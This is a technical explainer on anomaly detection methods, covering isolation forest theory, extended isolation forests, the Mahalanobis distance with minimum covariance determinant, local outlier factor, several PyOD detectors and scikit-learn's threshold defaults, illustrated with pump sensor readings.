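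For data with a single feature, the expected path length has an exact formula. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, derived an analytical expression for the score in the limit of infinitely many trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived a short formula by treating tree growth as a random walk. For a reading xᵢ, the walk follows the leftmost and rightmost training readings still in the same group as xᵢ. Each split moves one of these two ends inwards, and the chance of a split in a particular gap is that gap's share of the distance between the ends. The walk stops when both ends have reached xᵢ, and the number of steps is the path length.

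Jain, Seth and Tomar (2026), in *Corrected mean depths and pairwise score fluctuations in isolation trees*, give a shorter derivation. Attach an alarm clock to each gap between neighbouring readings. The clock rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, with a rate equal to the length of the gap. If the tree splits the gaps in the order in which the clocks ring, the next gap in any group is chosen in proportion to its length, as the algorithm requires. A gap adds a split to the path of xᵢ only if its clock rings before those of all the gaps between it and xᵢ, since any earlier split would already have put the two in different groups. The probability of this is the length of the gap divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected path length:

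E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ (gap length) / (distance from xᵢ to the far end of the gap)

Szalai and Horváth (2026) point out in *RIFT* that each term measures how large a gap looks from xᵢ. A gap next to xᵢ always contributes 1, and a short gap far away contributes almost nothing.

| Reading | Contributions of the three gaps | Expected path length | Score in the papers | `score_samples` | `decision_function` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
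| −1.1 | 1 + 0.125 + 0.984 | 2.109 | 0.454 | −0.454 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 1 + 1 + 0.998 | 2.998 | 0.326 | −0.326 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 + 1 + 1 | 2.875 | 0.341 | −0.341 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.014 + 0.002 + 1 | 1.016 | 0.684 | −0.684 | −0.184 |

The scores use c(4) = 1.852. The formula assumes fully grown trees, while scikit-learn stops after two splits here. This doesn't change the scores, because a group of two readings always needs exactly one more split, which matches c(2) = 1. A real forest of 100 trees gives the same values apart from a small random error, and only the reading 100 falls below the threshold.

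The logarithm in c(n) is a poor approximation for so few points. With the exact value of c(4), 2.167, the reading −1.1 would score 0.509 and also count as an anomaly. For 256 readings, the approximation is off by only 0.004.

### Readings outside the training range

The trees split only between training readings, so the expected path length of a new reading between two neighbours is a linear interpolation of theirs. The documentation's example uses 0.1, 0 and 90 as test readings. Their expected path lengths are 2.87, 2.81 and 1.20, and their scores are 0.341, 0.350 and 0.637, so `predict` accepts 0.1 and 0 and flags 90, as the documentation shows. The score reaches 0.5 at about 55. Because the outlier at 100 widens the range of possible splits, the detector would accept a reading of 50, even though the nearest ordinary reading is 0.5.

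Outside the range of the training readings, the score stops changing. Every split lies below 100, so a reading of 1,000 goes the same way as 100 at every split and gets the same score, 0.684. Similarly, −1,000 gets the same score as −1.1, 0.454, and the detector accepts it. With a single feature, the detector can therefore flag a distant novelty only if it also flags the most extreme training reading on that side.

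Subsampling doesn't remove this limit, because the highest training reading and anything above it follow the same path even in trees built without that reading. The limit also applies to each feature when there are several. A pump reading with a vibration of 1,000 mm/s and an ordinary temperature gets exactly the same score as one with the highest vibration in the training data and the same temperature.

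With 43,000 clean training readings from one sensor, an isolation forest with its threshold just above the score of the highest reading flags everything beyond that reading and only a few of the training readings. But the engineers cannot tell from the score whether the vibration is slightly or far above the healthy range. The one-class SVM's scores do not rank very distant readings either, but with a Gaussian kernel it flags all of them.

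### Density and position

The formula also shows how the score of an isolation forest differs from a density. Jain and colleagues calculated the expected path length of a new reading x when n training readings come from a density f on an interval from a to b. For large n and x inside the interval it is approximately

2 ln n + 0.654 + 2 ln f(x) + ln((x − a)(b − x))

At either end of the interval it is approximately ln n + 0.577 + ln(f × (b − a)), with f evaluated at that end. Zheng and colleagues' additive constants were too high, by 2.5 splits inside the interval and by 1 at its ends, and these formulas correct them. The correction does not affect comparisons between two interior points.

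The term with f(x) raises the expected number of splits in dense regions, and the last term raises it near the centre. If the density is uniform between 0 and 1 and n is 256, isolating a reading in the middle takes about 10.4 splits and isolating one at either end takes 6.1, so their scores are 0.50 and 0.66. A density level set would not distinguish the two readings. The isolation forest scores the middle reading as more normal because it has neighbours on both sides, and splits have to remove both groups.

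Jain and colleagues also found that a reading inside the interval takes half a split more to isolate, on average, if it is in the tree's sample. This hardly matters for the pump data, where any one reading is in fewer than 1% of the trees. But with 256 rows or fewer, every tree's sample contains every training reading. The extra half split lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.48, so new normal readings will look slightly more abnormal than the training readings did.

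### Masking, swamping and the size of the subsample

An isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 readings, although most statistical methods improve with more data. The usual justification is that large samples cause masking and swamping.

Masking happens when anomalies make one another harder to detect. Suppose that 430 of a sensor's 43,000 readings come from a fault and form a tight cluster, separated from the normal readings by a gap as wide as the whole normal range. Assume the readings are evenly spaced within each group. If a tree used all of them, isolating a reading in the middle of the cluster would take 13.6 splits on average, because the tree has to separate it from hundreds of other faulty readings. The two outermost normal readings would take only 11.7 and 12.2 splits, so they would score 0.67 and 0.66, higher than the faulty reading's 0.63.

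A subsample of 256 contains about three faulty readings. Isolating each one takes between 3.2 and 3.7 splits and gives it a score of about 0.8, while the outermost normal readings take at least 6.6 splits and score at most 0.64. Subsampling widens the gap between the two groups' scores, so a threshold between them is easy to find.

Subsampling has a smaller effect on the ranking. Even with the full sample, only about six normal readings at the two ends would rank as more abnormal than the middle of the cluster. By the formula above, the difference in path length between two interior points does not depend on n once n is large. So in one dimension, subsampling improves the ranking mainly when it leaves only a few members of a cluster in each tree.

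Swamping occurs when normal readings close to an anomaly lengthen its path. If the normal readings are Gaussian and a fault produces a reading 3.5 standard deviations above the average, about 10 of 43,000 normal readings are even higher. In a tree that used all the data, the faulty reading would lie among them. Only about 6% of subsamples of 256 contain a normal reading that high, so in most trees the faulty reading is higher than all the normal ones.

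Small subsamples also make the ranking more stable. Jain and colleagues proved that when each tree uses n of the N training readings, the difference between two points' expected path lengths varies across training sets with a variance proportional to n/N. In a simulation where n and N were both 256, the standard deviation was 1.04 splits, as large as the effect of a density 1.65 times higher. Drawing 256 readings per tree from a pool of 43,000 would bring it below 0.1. The proof covers fully grown trees with one feature, and nobody has yet proved the result for trees with a depth limit.

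Random variation between trees adds to this. Zheng and colleagues proved that the average path length converges as the number of trees grows, but their bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With 256 readings and 100 trees, it shows only that the probability of an error of one split is at most 1, which is true of any probability. In their experiments, the error fell rapidly between 100 and 1,000 trees. Scikit-learn's user guide shows how to add trees to a fitted forest without starting again, by setting `warm_start=True` and a larger `n_estimators`.

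The library isotree, which David Cortes wrote for R and Python, uses up to 10,000 rows per tree by default, rather than the 256 that others recommend, and builds 500 trees. Cortes (2024), in *Package ‘isotree’*, considers his defaults more likely to produce good models, but says smaller subsamples help on some datasets, especially when each split uses one feature.

### Which anomalies are easy to isolate

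Zheng and colleagues used their formula to compare the isolation forest with a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a point by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. They asked how far an anomaly must be from the normal readings before a detector ranks it as the most abnormal point. The answer depends on the longest gap U and the shortest gap L between neighbouring normal readings, and on their ratio κ = U/L, which measures how unevenly the readings are spaced.

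The table gives their results for n₀ normal readings. The last two columns use the same definitions for about 250 evenly spaced normal readings and give the gap as a multiple of the spacing.

| Anomaly | Gap for the isolation forest | Gap for k nearest neighbours | Even spacing, isolation forest | Even spacing, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at the edge | U × κ | U + (k − 1)(U − L)/2 | just over 1 | just over 1 |
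| One reading in the middle | grows like √(n₀κ), on both sides | grows like k(U − L), on both sides | 17 | 2.2 |
| A cluster of n₁ readings at the edge | grows like n₁²κ | grows like k(U − L) | 26 for five readings | 7 for five readings |

A single split can isolate an anomaly at the edge. An anomaly in the middle needs at least two, and the normal readings on both sides also lengthen its path. It therefore has to lie much further from its neighbours before its path is shorter than that of an ordinary reading at the edge. Readings in a cluster also have to be separated from one another, which explains the factor n₁². This is another reason to subsample, because a smaller sample contains fewer members of the cluster.

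In the evenly spaced example, the nearest-neighbour detector needs a smaller gap than the isolation forest to detect an anomaly in the middle or a cluster of anomalies, but its results depend on k. With k = 4, each of the five clustered anomalies has all its nearest neighbours inside the cluster, and the detector misses the middle one however wide the gap is. The isolation forest has no such parameter. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the forest is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle but adapts better to different kinds of anomalies.

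The gap U × κ covers the worst case. A narrower gap can be enough, but for some arrangements of the normal readings, another point would then rank as more abnormal. The theorems also assume that κ is at least √(n + 3). Zheng and colleagues found this true for 930,738 of the 930,751 columns without repeated values in public benchmark datasets. Evenly spaced readings violate the assumption because their κ is 1, so the last two columns of the table come directly from the path-length formula and the neighbour distances.

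### Why the formula stops at one feature

With one feature, a split to the left of a reading does not affect the gaps on its right, so the two sides contribute separately. With two features this is no longer true, because a split on temperature removes some pump readings from the group, along with their vibration values. The gaps available to the next split on vibration therefore depend on where the temperature split fell.

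Zheng and colleagues show the failure with the four points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). The expected path length of (3, 4) is 745/288, but the contributions from the two sides add up to 744/288. The expected path length of (1, 1) is 491/288, but averaging its path lengths in each feature alone gives 492/288. These errors are tiny, but they rule out both obvious ways to extend the formula. Five points in two dimensions already lead to at least six different formulas, depending on their arrangement. The three cases above are therefore exact for one sensor but only a guide for the pump's two sensors.

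Szalai and Horváth avoid the problem with a different method, which connects the points by a minimum spanning tree (the network of shortest total length that links them all) and adds up the apparent sizes of its edges as seen from each point. With one feature, this reproduces the formula exactly. On ADBench, a collection of benchmark datasets, the method was about as accurate as the isolation forest, and the version with subsamples varied much less between random seeds.

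In practice, extra features can make an outlier harder to detect. If only one of 100 sensors shows a fault, a path of eight splits has less than an 8% chance of testing that sensor, so the fault can shorten the path in only about 8 of the 100 trees.

Isolation forests also struggle to find points whose values are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, in *PIDForest* (2019), give the example of a white elephant in a table of all the world's animals. There are many elephants and many white animals, so a tree can isolate the white elephant only if it happens to split on both species and colour. Their forest chooses splits that separate sparse regions from dense ones. They reported that it performed best on 6 of 12 real datasets, and that no other algorithm they tested was best on more than 3.

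### False bands along the axes

Every split tests one feature, so in two dimensions every cut is a vertical or horizontal line. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) mapped the resulting scores for a round Gaussian cloud centred on (0, 0). The scores should depend only on the distance from the centre, but in bands running outwards from the cloud along both axes, points scored as more normal than equally distant points in other directions.

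The points (4, 0) and (3, 3) lie at similar distances from the centre, 4 and 4.2 standard deviations. The point (3, 3) is extreme in both features, so a cut in either can isolate it. The point (4, 0) is extreme only in the first feature, so only a cut in that feature can separate it from the cloud early. Its path is therefore longer, and the forest scores it as more ordinary than (3, 3).

Two clouds produce a worse error. Hariri and colleagues placed them at (0, 10) and (10, 0) and found two "ghost" clusters, areas near (0, 0) and (10, 10) that have ordinary scores but contain no data. Once a vertical cut has separated the clouds, the point (0, 0) is in the same group as the cloud at (0, 10). It lies far below this cloud, but a point beyond the range of a group goes the same way at each cut as the group's most extreme point in that direction. The trees therefore give (0, 0) the same path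 as a point on the cloud's lower edge with an ordinary first coordinate. If a horizontal cut separates the clouds, (0, 0) gets the same path as a point on the left edge of the cloud at (10, 0) with an ordinary second coordinate.

The Extended Isolation Forest cuts in random directions instead. At each split it draws a direction n, with every coordinate from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a point p at random within the range of the current group. A reading x goes left if

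(x − p) · n ≤ 0

and right otherwise. In two dimensions the cuts are then sloping lines, and in more dimensions they are tilted planes. Everything else stays as in the original algorithm, including c(n) and the score. The user can also set some coordinates of n to zero, so that each cut involves fewer features. With only one nonzero coordinate, the method is the standard isolation forest again.

The bands and ghost clusters disappeared from the maps. In round clouds of two, three and four dimensions, beyond about three standard deviations from the centre, the scores of points at the same distance varied much less. The variation shrank as each cut used more features. Hariri and colleagues also trained both versions on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies. For the two clouds, the AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision,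 rose from 0.303 to 0.997.

They designed those examples to expose the bands, and the gains on real data were smaller:

| Dataset | Features | AUROC, standard forest | AUROC, extended forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio | 21 | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.850 | 0.913 |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.714 | 0.778 |

Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time or in the number of trees needed. They also tried a simpler remedy, rotating each tree's subsample by a random angle before growing a standard tree. This removes most of the bands too, but each point must then be rotated separately for every tree at scoring time, and it is less clear how to choose the rotation in more than two dimensions.

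Sloping cuts add up values from different sensors, so changing the units of one sensor changes which direction dominates in an extended isolation forest, though it has no effect on a standard one. In raw units, the pump's temperature would count ten times as much in each cut as its vibration, so users should standardise the columns first, as with the one-class SVM. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes use of this property by tilting the random cuts towards or away from chosen axes, which makes the forest more sensitive to some features than to others.

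Scikit-learn has no option for sloping cuts, but the isotree library does. Its `ndim` parameter sets the number of features in each split. A value of 1 gives the standard forest, and Cortes suggests trying 2 or 3 for purely numerical data. With `ndim` above 1, isotree standardises the features at each split by default. Setting `ndim=1`, `sample_size=256`, `ntrees=100` and `missing_action="fail"` imitates scikit-learn. Isotree also implements several other variants, including Liu, Ting and Zhou's SCiForest, which chooses cuts less randomly to find clustered anomalies.

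Another isotree option, `penalize_range`, gives the readings 100 and 1,000 different scores. At each split, it subtracts 1 from a reading's path length if the reading is further from the split value than the width of the current group. In the four-reading example, the group is 101.1 wide at the first split and the split value is at most 100. A reading of 1,000 is therefore always far enough away to have its path length reduced by 1, while a reading of 100 never is.

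The option is off by default, and it had almost no effect in a comparison in Cortes's *Isolation forests* (2021). It changed the AUROC by at most 0.0012 across the six datasets with results for the extended forest. If the forests were trained on the anomalies too, as is common in such benchmarks, few readings would have been far enough outside the training range for the option to matter. Novelty detection with clean training data would be a better test.

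## What do EllipticEnvelope and LocalOutlierFactor assume about normal data?

`EllipticEnvelope` assumes that normal data form a single, roughly Gaussian cluster, whereas one-class SVMs and isolation forests can accept normal data of many shapes. `LocalOutlierFactor` assumes only that a normal point is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the pump's vibration and temperature rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. As before, vibration averages 2 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.3, and temperature averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 2.6 mm/s and 66 °C is two standard deviations high on both sensors, which happens when the pump works hard. A reading of 2.6 mm/s and 54 °C is just as far from average on each sensor, but it breaks the pattern because vibration is high while the bearing temperature is low.

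The Mahalanobis distance separates these two readings. For a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, the squared distance of x is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With two features, this becomes

d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

where u and v are the two values in standard deviations from their means and r is the correlation. The hot reading has u = v = 2 and d² = 1.6/0.36 = 4.4. The cool one has v = −2 and d² = 14.4/0.36 = 40.

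A Gaussian density depends on x only through d² and falls as d² grows, so its level sets are the ellipses of constant d². The ellipse that holds 97.5% of the data is therefore the smallest region that does. If μ and Σ are exact, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, the chance that d² exceeds t is exp(−t/2), so the 97.5% cut-off is −2 ln 0.025 = 7.38. At this cut-off, the hot reading passes and the cool one fails. With one feature, the cut-off is 5.02.

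A change of units alters Σ and x together and leaves d² as it was, so users don't need to standardise the columns first.

### How outliers hide themselves

In practice μ and Σ come from the data, and outliers distort them. Take ten temperatures, two of them from a fault:

58, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 70, 70

The mean is 62 and the variance is 17.2, but the eight normal readings alone have a mean of 60 and a variance of 1.5. A reading of 70 has d² = 8²/17.2 = 3.7, well below the cut-off of 5.02. The two outliers have shifted the mean towards them and increased the variance so much that they fall inside the ellipse.

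Moving the outliers further away hardly makes them easier to detect. If a share ε of the data sits at one distant point, its d² approaches (1 − ε)/ε as the distance grows, whatever the number of features. For two readings in ten the limit is 4, so even two readings of 1,000 °C would go unflagged. With two features and a cut-off of 7.38, a tight clump that makes up more than 12% of the data can never be flagged this way.

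This is the same masking that subsampling reduces in an isolation forest, and it occurs in real data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, measured it on the chemical analyses of 59 Italian wines. With two constituents, malic acid and proline, three wines were mild outliers by ordinary distance, while eight were outliers by robust distance. With all 13 constituents, seven wines stood out clearly by robust distance, but ordinary distance flagged none of them.

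### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust distances use a mean and covariance estimated from the most concentrated part of the data. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator looks for the h points, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A smaller determinant means a smaller ellipse, so these are the h points that fit into the tightest ellipse. By default, scikit-learn uses h = (n + p + 1)/2 for n points and p features, which is 6 for the ten temperatures.

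*Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) notes that the estimator can withstand up to n − h outliers. That is four of the ten temperatures here, and just under half of a large dataset. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) explains that masking stops because points outside the chosen subset do not affect the distances of other points, so an extreme outlier cannot hide a milder one.

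Checking every subset is impossible beyond small samples, since 100 points have about 10²⁹ subsets of size 51. Rousseeuw and van Driessen (1999), in *A fast algorithm for the minimum covariance determinant estimator*, introduced the approximation that scikit-learn uses, FastMCD:

1. Draw p + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the distance of every point from that mean and keep the h nearest.
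3. Recompute the mean and covariance from these h points, then again keep the h points nearest to the new mean. This is the concentration step, or C-step, and it never increases the determinant.
4. Take two C-steps from each of many random starts, and continue only with the 10 subsets that have the lowest determinants.
5. Repeat the C-step on those 10 until nothing changes, and keep the best.

The small random start matters because a small sample is more likely to contain no outliers. If 20% of the readings are outliers, three random readings are all normal about half the time, while a random half of a large dataset almost always includes some outliers.

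The algorithm often recovers from a bad start. Suppose it starts from 62 and 70 in the ten temperatures, which have a mean of 66. The six readings nearest to 66 are 60, 61, 61, 62, 70 and 70, with a mean of 64 and a variance of 18.3. The six nearest to 64 are 59, 60, 60, 61, 61 and 62, with a variance of 0.92, so one C-step has removed both outliers. The search can stop there, because 59 and 62 are equally far from the new mean of 60.5. A start from 59 and 61 finds the best subset, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61 and 61, with a variance of 0.67. The algorithm therefore needs many starts, and even then it isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

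The tightest 60% of a Gaussian sample has too small a variance, so the estimator multiplies it by a correction factor. Here the factor is 4.66, which raises the variance to 3.1 and gives a reading of 70 a d² of 100/3.1 = 32. The estimator then drops every reading beyond the 97.5% cut-off and recomputes the mean and covariance from the rest. The eight normal readings remain, with a mean of 60 and a variance of 1.5. This raises d² for the outliers to 67, before another small correction.

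This last step also recovers precision. According to Hubert and colleagues, with two features and h at half the data, the raw estimator's variances are only 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones on Gaussian data, or about as noisy as ordinary variances from 6% of the sample. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 45.5%.

`EllipticEnvelope` returns −d² as its score. For its labels, it sets the threshold to flag a fixed share of the training points, given by `contamination` (0.1 by default), rather than using the chi-squared cut-off. On clean Gaussian data with two features, the default puts the boundary near d² = 4.6.

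### Two clusters, or too few rows

Suppose the pump runs at full load 70% of the time and idles for the rest, and the two modes give well-separated clusters. The h most concentrated points come from the full-load cluster, so the ellipse centres on it and every idle reading is far outside. With the default threshold, `EllipticEnvelope` then enlarges the ellipse until it holds 90% of the training data. The larger ellipse includes two thirds of the idle readings and much of the empty space between the modes, where a fault could go unnoticed. According to scikit-learn's `MinCovDet` page, the algorithm is likely to fail on such data.

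One remedy is to fit a separate ellipse to each mode, if the engineers know which mode each reading came from. For curved clusters, *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) applies a regularised version of the estimator in a kernel's feature space, so the boundary doesn't have to be an ellipse.

Too few rows per feature cause a different failure. The estimator needs h > p, because a covariance matrix computed from p or fewer points has a determinant of zero. That requires n > 2p, and Hubert and colleagues recommend n > 5p. Scikit-learn's reference page recommends n > p². For 100 sensors, these recommendations mean more than 500 rows and more than 10,000 rows.

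For clean Gaussian data and the ordinary covariance, d² for a new reading follows a scaled F distribution exactly. With 100 features and 500 training rows, a chi-squared cut-off that should flag 2.5% of new normal readings flags about 40%. With 10,000 rows it flags 3.1%. The ellipse fitted to a small sample follows that sample's chance variation, so more new readings fall outside it. The robust estimator does somewhat worse because it is fitted to fewer rows. Hubert and colleagues note that the chi-squared cut-off often flags too many of the training points themselves, and that an F distribution fits better when n is small. Their wine data, with 59 rows and 13 features, have slightly too few rows to meet their own rule.

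### How the local outlier factor works

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) starts from data with clusters of different densities. Suppose idle readings lie 0.1 apart, full-load readings lie 1 apart, and one stray reading lies 0.8 beyond the last idle reading. The stray is eight times as far from its nearest neighbour as idle readings are from theirs, but full-load readings are even farther apart. Any single distance limit that flags the stray therefore also flags every full-load reading.

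The local outlier factor (LOF) compares each point with its own neighbours in four steps:

- The k-distance of a point o is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, without counting o itself.
- The reachability distance from p to o is the larger of the actual distance and the k-distance of o: reach(p, o) = max(k-distance(o), d(p, o)).
- The local reachability density of p, lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
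- LOF(p) is the average of lrd(o)/lrd(p) over those neighbours o.

An ordinary point has a LOF near 1. The reachability distance treats all points very close to o as equally far from it, which smooths out small random differences in spacing.

The points 0, 1, 2 and 6 with k = 2 show the calculation:

| Point | Neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances | lrd | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
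| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 0.500 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 5 | 4, 5 | 0.222 | 2.625 |

The neighbours of the point 6 have an average density of (0.667 + 0.5)/2 = 0.583, so its LOF is 0.583/0.222 = 2.625. By default, scikit-learn flags points whose negated LOF is below −1.5, so it flags 6 and accepts the others. The point 1 scores worse than 0 and 2 although it lies between them, which is an artefact of the small k. Breunig and colleagues found that with k below 10, even evenly distributed data can contain points with a LOF well above 1.

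With k = 4, the stray reading near the idle mode has a LOF of about 3.6, while readings inside either mode have a LOF of 1. The stray reading's fourth-nearest neighbour is only 1.1 away, compared with 2 for a typical full-load reading, so a detector based on that distance would rank the stray reading as more normal than every full-load reading.

LOF uses ordinary distances, so the columns need standardising. If a sensor rounds its output, a reading can have k or more exact copies, which makes that reading's average reachability distance zero and its density infinite. A reading one rounding step away can then look extremely isolated. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

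### Why 20 or 35 neighbours

Breunig and colleagues give k two limits, which scikit-learn's user guide repeats. It should be larger than the smallest group that counts as a cluster, so that other points can be outliers relative to that group, and smaller than the largest group of nearby points that could all be anomalies. According to the guide, users rarely know either number, but the default of 20 works well in general. When more than 10% of the data are outliers, the guide recommends a larger value and uses 35 in its example. With that many outliers, an outlier's 20 nearest neighbours may include many other outliers with equally low density.

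A clump of anomalies larger than k escapes completely. Suppose that m faulty readings nearly coincide, at a distance D from a large normal cluster in which the typical reachability distance is r. If m is greater than k, every neighbour of a faulty reading is another faulty reading with the same density, and its LOF is 1. If m is k or less, some neighbours must come from the normal cluster, and the LOF is approximately

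((m − 1) + (k − m + 1) × D/r) / k

With k = 20 and D = 10r, a clump of 10 readings has a LOF of about 6. A clump of 20 has a LOF of 1.45, which is below the default threshold, so its readings are labelled normal. A clump of 21 has a LOF of 1. Raising k to 35 gives the clump of 20 a LOF of 5.1.

Nearby clumps can also act as one. Breunig and colleagues give an example with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, in which the 10 points are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. The 35 points become outliers only from k = 45, because their neighbourhoods take in the 10 nearby points before reaching the group of 500, and the two smaller groups together hold 45 points. Breunig and colleagues therefore recommend computing LOF for a range of k and ranking each point by its highest LOF, which in scikit-learn means fitting one detector per value of k.

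None of this affects novelty detection with clean training data, because new readings are never one another's neighbours there.

### Four detectors from PyOD

PyOD 3's documentation lists 61 detectors for tables, time series, graphs, text, images and audio. They include versions of all the methods above. Four others are common for tables but have no ready-made detector class in scikit-learn. In all four, higher scores mean more abnormal points.

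**Nearest-neighbour distance (kNN).** Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, rank points by the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour:

score(x) = d(x, k-th nearest training point)

PyOD can also use the average or the median distance to the k neighbours. The distance is large where the data are sparse, so cutting the score at one value approximates a density level set. The method assumes that one density level suits the whole dataset, and it fails on the stray idle reading above, but it is simpler than LOF and less erratic for small k. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 6 with k = 2, the distances to the second neighbour are 2, 1, 2 and 5, so the point at 1, in the middle of the cluster, correctly gets the lowest score.

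**Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS).** Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, build one histogram per feature, scale its tallest bar to 1, and add up the logarithms of the inverse heights:

score(x) = Σⱼ log(1 / histⱼ(x))

Here histⱼ(x) is the height of the bar that contains x's value in feature j. Summing the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the heights, which is correct only if the features are independent. For the pump, the bars two standard deviations from the mean on either side are about 0.14 high. The hot and cool readings therefore both score 4, although their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40.

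**ECOD.** Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, replace the histogram with tail probabilities, which need no choice of bins. For each feature j, let Lⱼ(x) be the share of readings at or below the value of x, and Rⱼ(x) the share at or above it. The score is the largest of three sums:

score(x) = max( −Σ log Lⱼ(x), −Σ log Rⱼ(x), −Σ log Tⱼ(x) )

Tⱼ is Lⱼ if feature j is skewed to the left and Rⱼ otherwise. The method assumes that features are independent and that anomalies lie in the tails. Because it reports a tail probability for each feature, engineers can see which sensor raised the score.

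ECOD handles the pump less well than the histogram does. The hot reading is in the upper tail of both sensors, so its right-hand sum is 3.78 + 3.78 = 7.6. The cool reading is in the upper tail of one and the lower tail of the other, so its left-hand and right-hand sums are both 3.8. By the published formula, the cool reading scores half as much as the hot one, unless vibration is skewed to the right and temperature to the left. ECOD also misses outliers in gaps. With one feature, a reading halfway between two equally common modes gets the lowest possible score, −log 0.5 = 0.69.

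**COPOD.** Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, arrive at nearly the same score from copulas. A copula is a function that describes how features depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each. In practice COPOD converts each value to its rank as a share of the data and adds up the logarithms of these tail probabilities:

score(x) = −Σⱼ log ûⱼ(x)

where ûⱼ(x) is the tail probability in feature j. Like ECOD, it compares the left, right and skewness-corrected versions. Adding the logarithms treats the features as independent, so the score ignores the dependence that a copula could describe, and it shares ECOD's assumptions.

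### The toy datasets

The scikit-learn example *Comparing anomaly detection algorithms for outlier detection on toy datasets* runs the library's five detectors on small two-dimensional datasets. Each dataset has 45 noise points scattered evenly over a square, and 255 or 300 other points that form one of five shapes: a round cluster, two equal clusters, a loose cluster beside a tight one, two interlocking crescents, or an even spread over a square. The example sets each detector's `nu` or `contamination` to match the share of noise, about 15%.

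`EllipticEnvelope` handles the noise but does badly on the datasets with more than one cluster, as expected from its assumption, while the isolation forest and LOF do reasonably well on them. LOF's advantage is clearest on the dataset with one loose and one tight cluster, where the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.3 and the tight cluster's peak density is 25 times the loose one's. The one-class SVM overfits a little on the evenly spread data, where no point is more abnormal than another.

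These pictures make the detectors look better than they are, because the scikit-learn developers chose the settings by hand, knowing the share of noise. They also warn that the intuition may not carry over to data with many features. Some of the noise is impossible to find, though, which makes the detectors look worse. The ellipse that holds 95% of the loose cluster covers 29% of the square, so about 13 of the 45 noise points fall among normal ones.

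### What each detector assumes

| Detector | Assumes about normal data | Catches | Misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OneClassSVM`, Gaussian kernel | Clean training data, with one length scale (`gamma`) that suits every region | Points far from all training data, including gaps between modes | Anomalies near outliers in the training data |
| `SGDOneClassSVM` with `Nystroem` | The same, with landmarks in every mode | The same | Flags rare normal modes that have no landmark |
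| `IsolationForest` | Random splits on single features need many steps to isolate normal points | Extreme values in a feature, and small clumps | Unusual combinations, points between modes, and how far a point lies beyond the training range |
| Extended isolation forest | The same for sloping cuts, with features in comparable units | Many points that the standard forest hides in bands and ghost clusters | Some points between modes |
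| `EllipticEnvelope` | One roughly Gaussian cluster, and many rows per feature | Broken correlations, and clumps smaller than half the data | Faults between modes; may flag a smaller normal mode |
| `LocalOutlierFactor` | A point is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours | Strays beside a tight cluster | Clumps of more than k anomalies in the training data |
| kNN distance | One density level suits all the data | Isolated points, including those in gaps | Strays beside a tight cluster when another cluster is loose; clumps of more than k |
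| HBOS | Independent features | Rare values in any feature, including gaps | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| ECOD and COPOD | Independent features, with one peak each | Extreme values, with the feature responsible | Gaps between modes, and unusual combinations |

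## What do the built-in thresholds mean, and what if the training data contain anomalies?

Scikit-learn's detectors flag a point when its score falls below `offset_`. Each detector sets this threshold differently, and most of the defaults do not correspond to a chosen false alarm rate. In the table, c is a number that the user passes as `contamination`.

| Detector | Default setting | `offset_` at the default | `offset_` with a number c |
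|---|---|---|---|
| `IsolationForest` | `contamination='auto'` | −0.5 | Percentile 100c of the training scores |
| `LocalOutlierFactor` | `contamination='auto'` | −1.5 | Percentile 100c of `negative_outlier_factor_` |
| `EllipticEnvelope` | `contamination=0.1` | 10th percentile of the training scores | Percentile 100c of the training scores |
| `OneClassSVM` | `nu=0.5` | The value ρ on the boundary, in LIBSVM's scale | No such parameter |
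| `SGDOneClassSVM` | `nu=0.5` | The value ρ that gradient descent reaches | No such parameter |

According to the user guide, `contamination` controls the threshold, but the two one-class SVMs do not have this parameter. Their `nu` limits the share of training points outside the boundary and also changes the fit. A numeric `contamination` must be above 0 and at most 0.5, and `EllipticEnvelope` does not accept `'auto'`.

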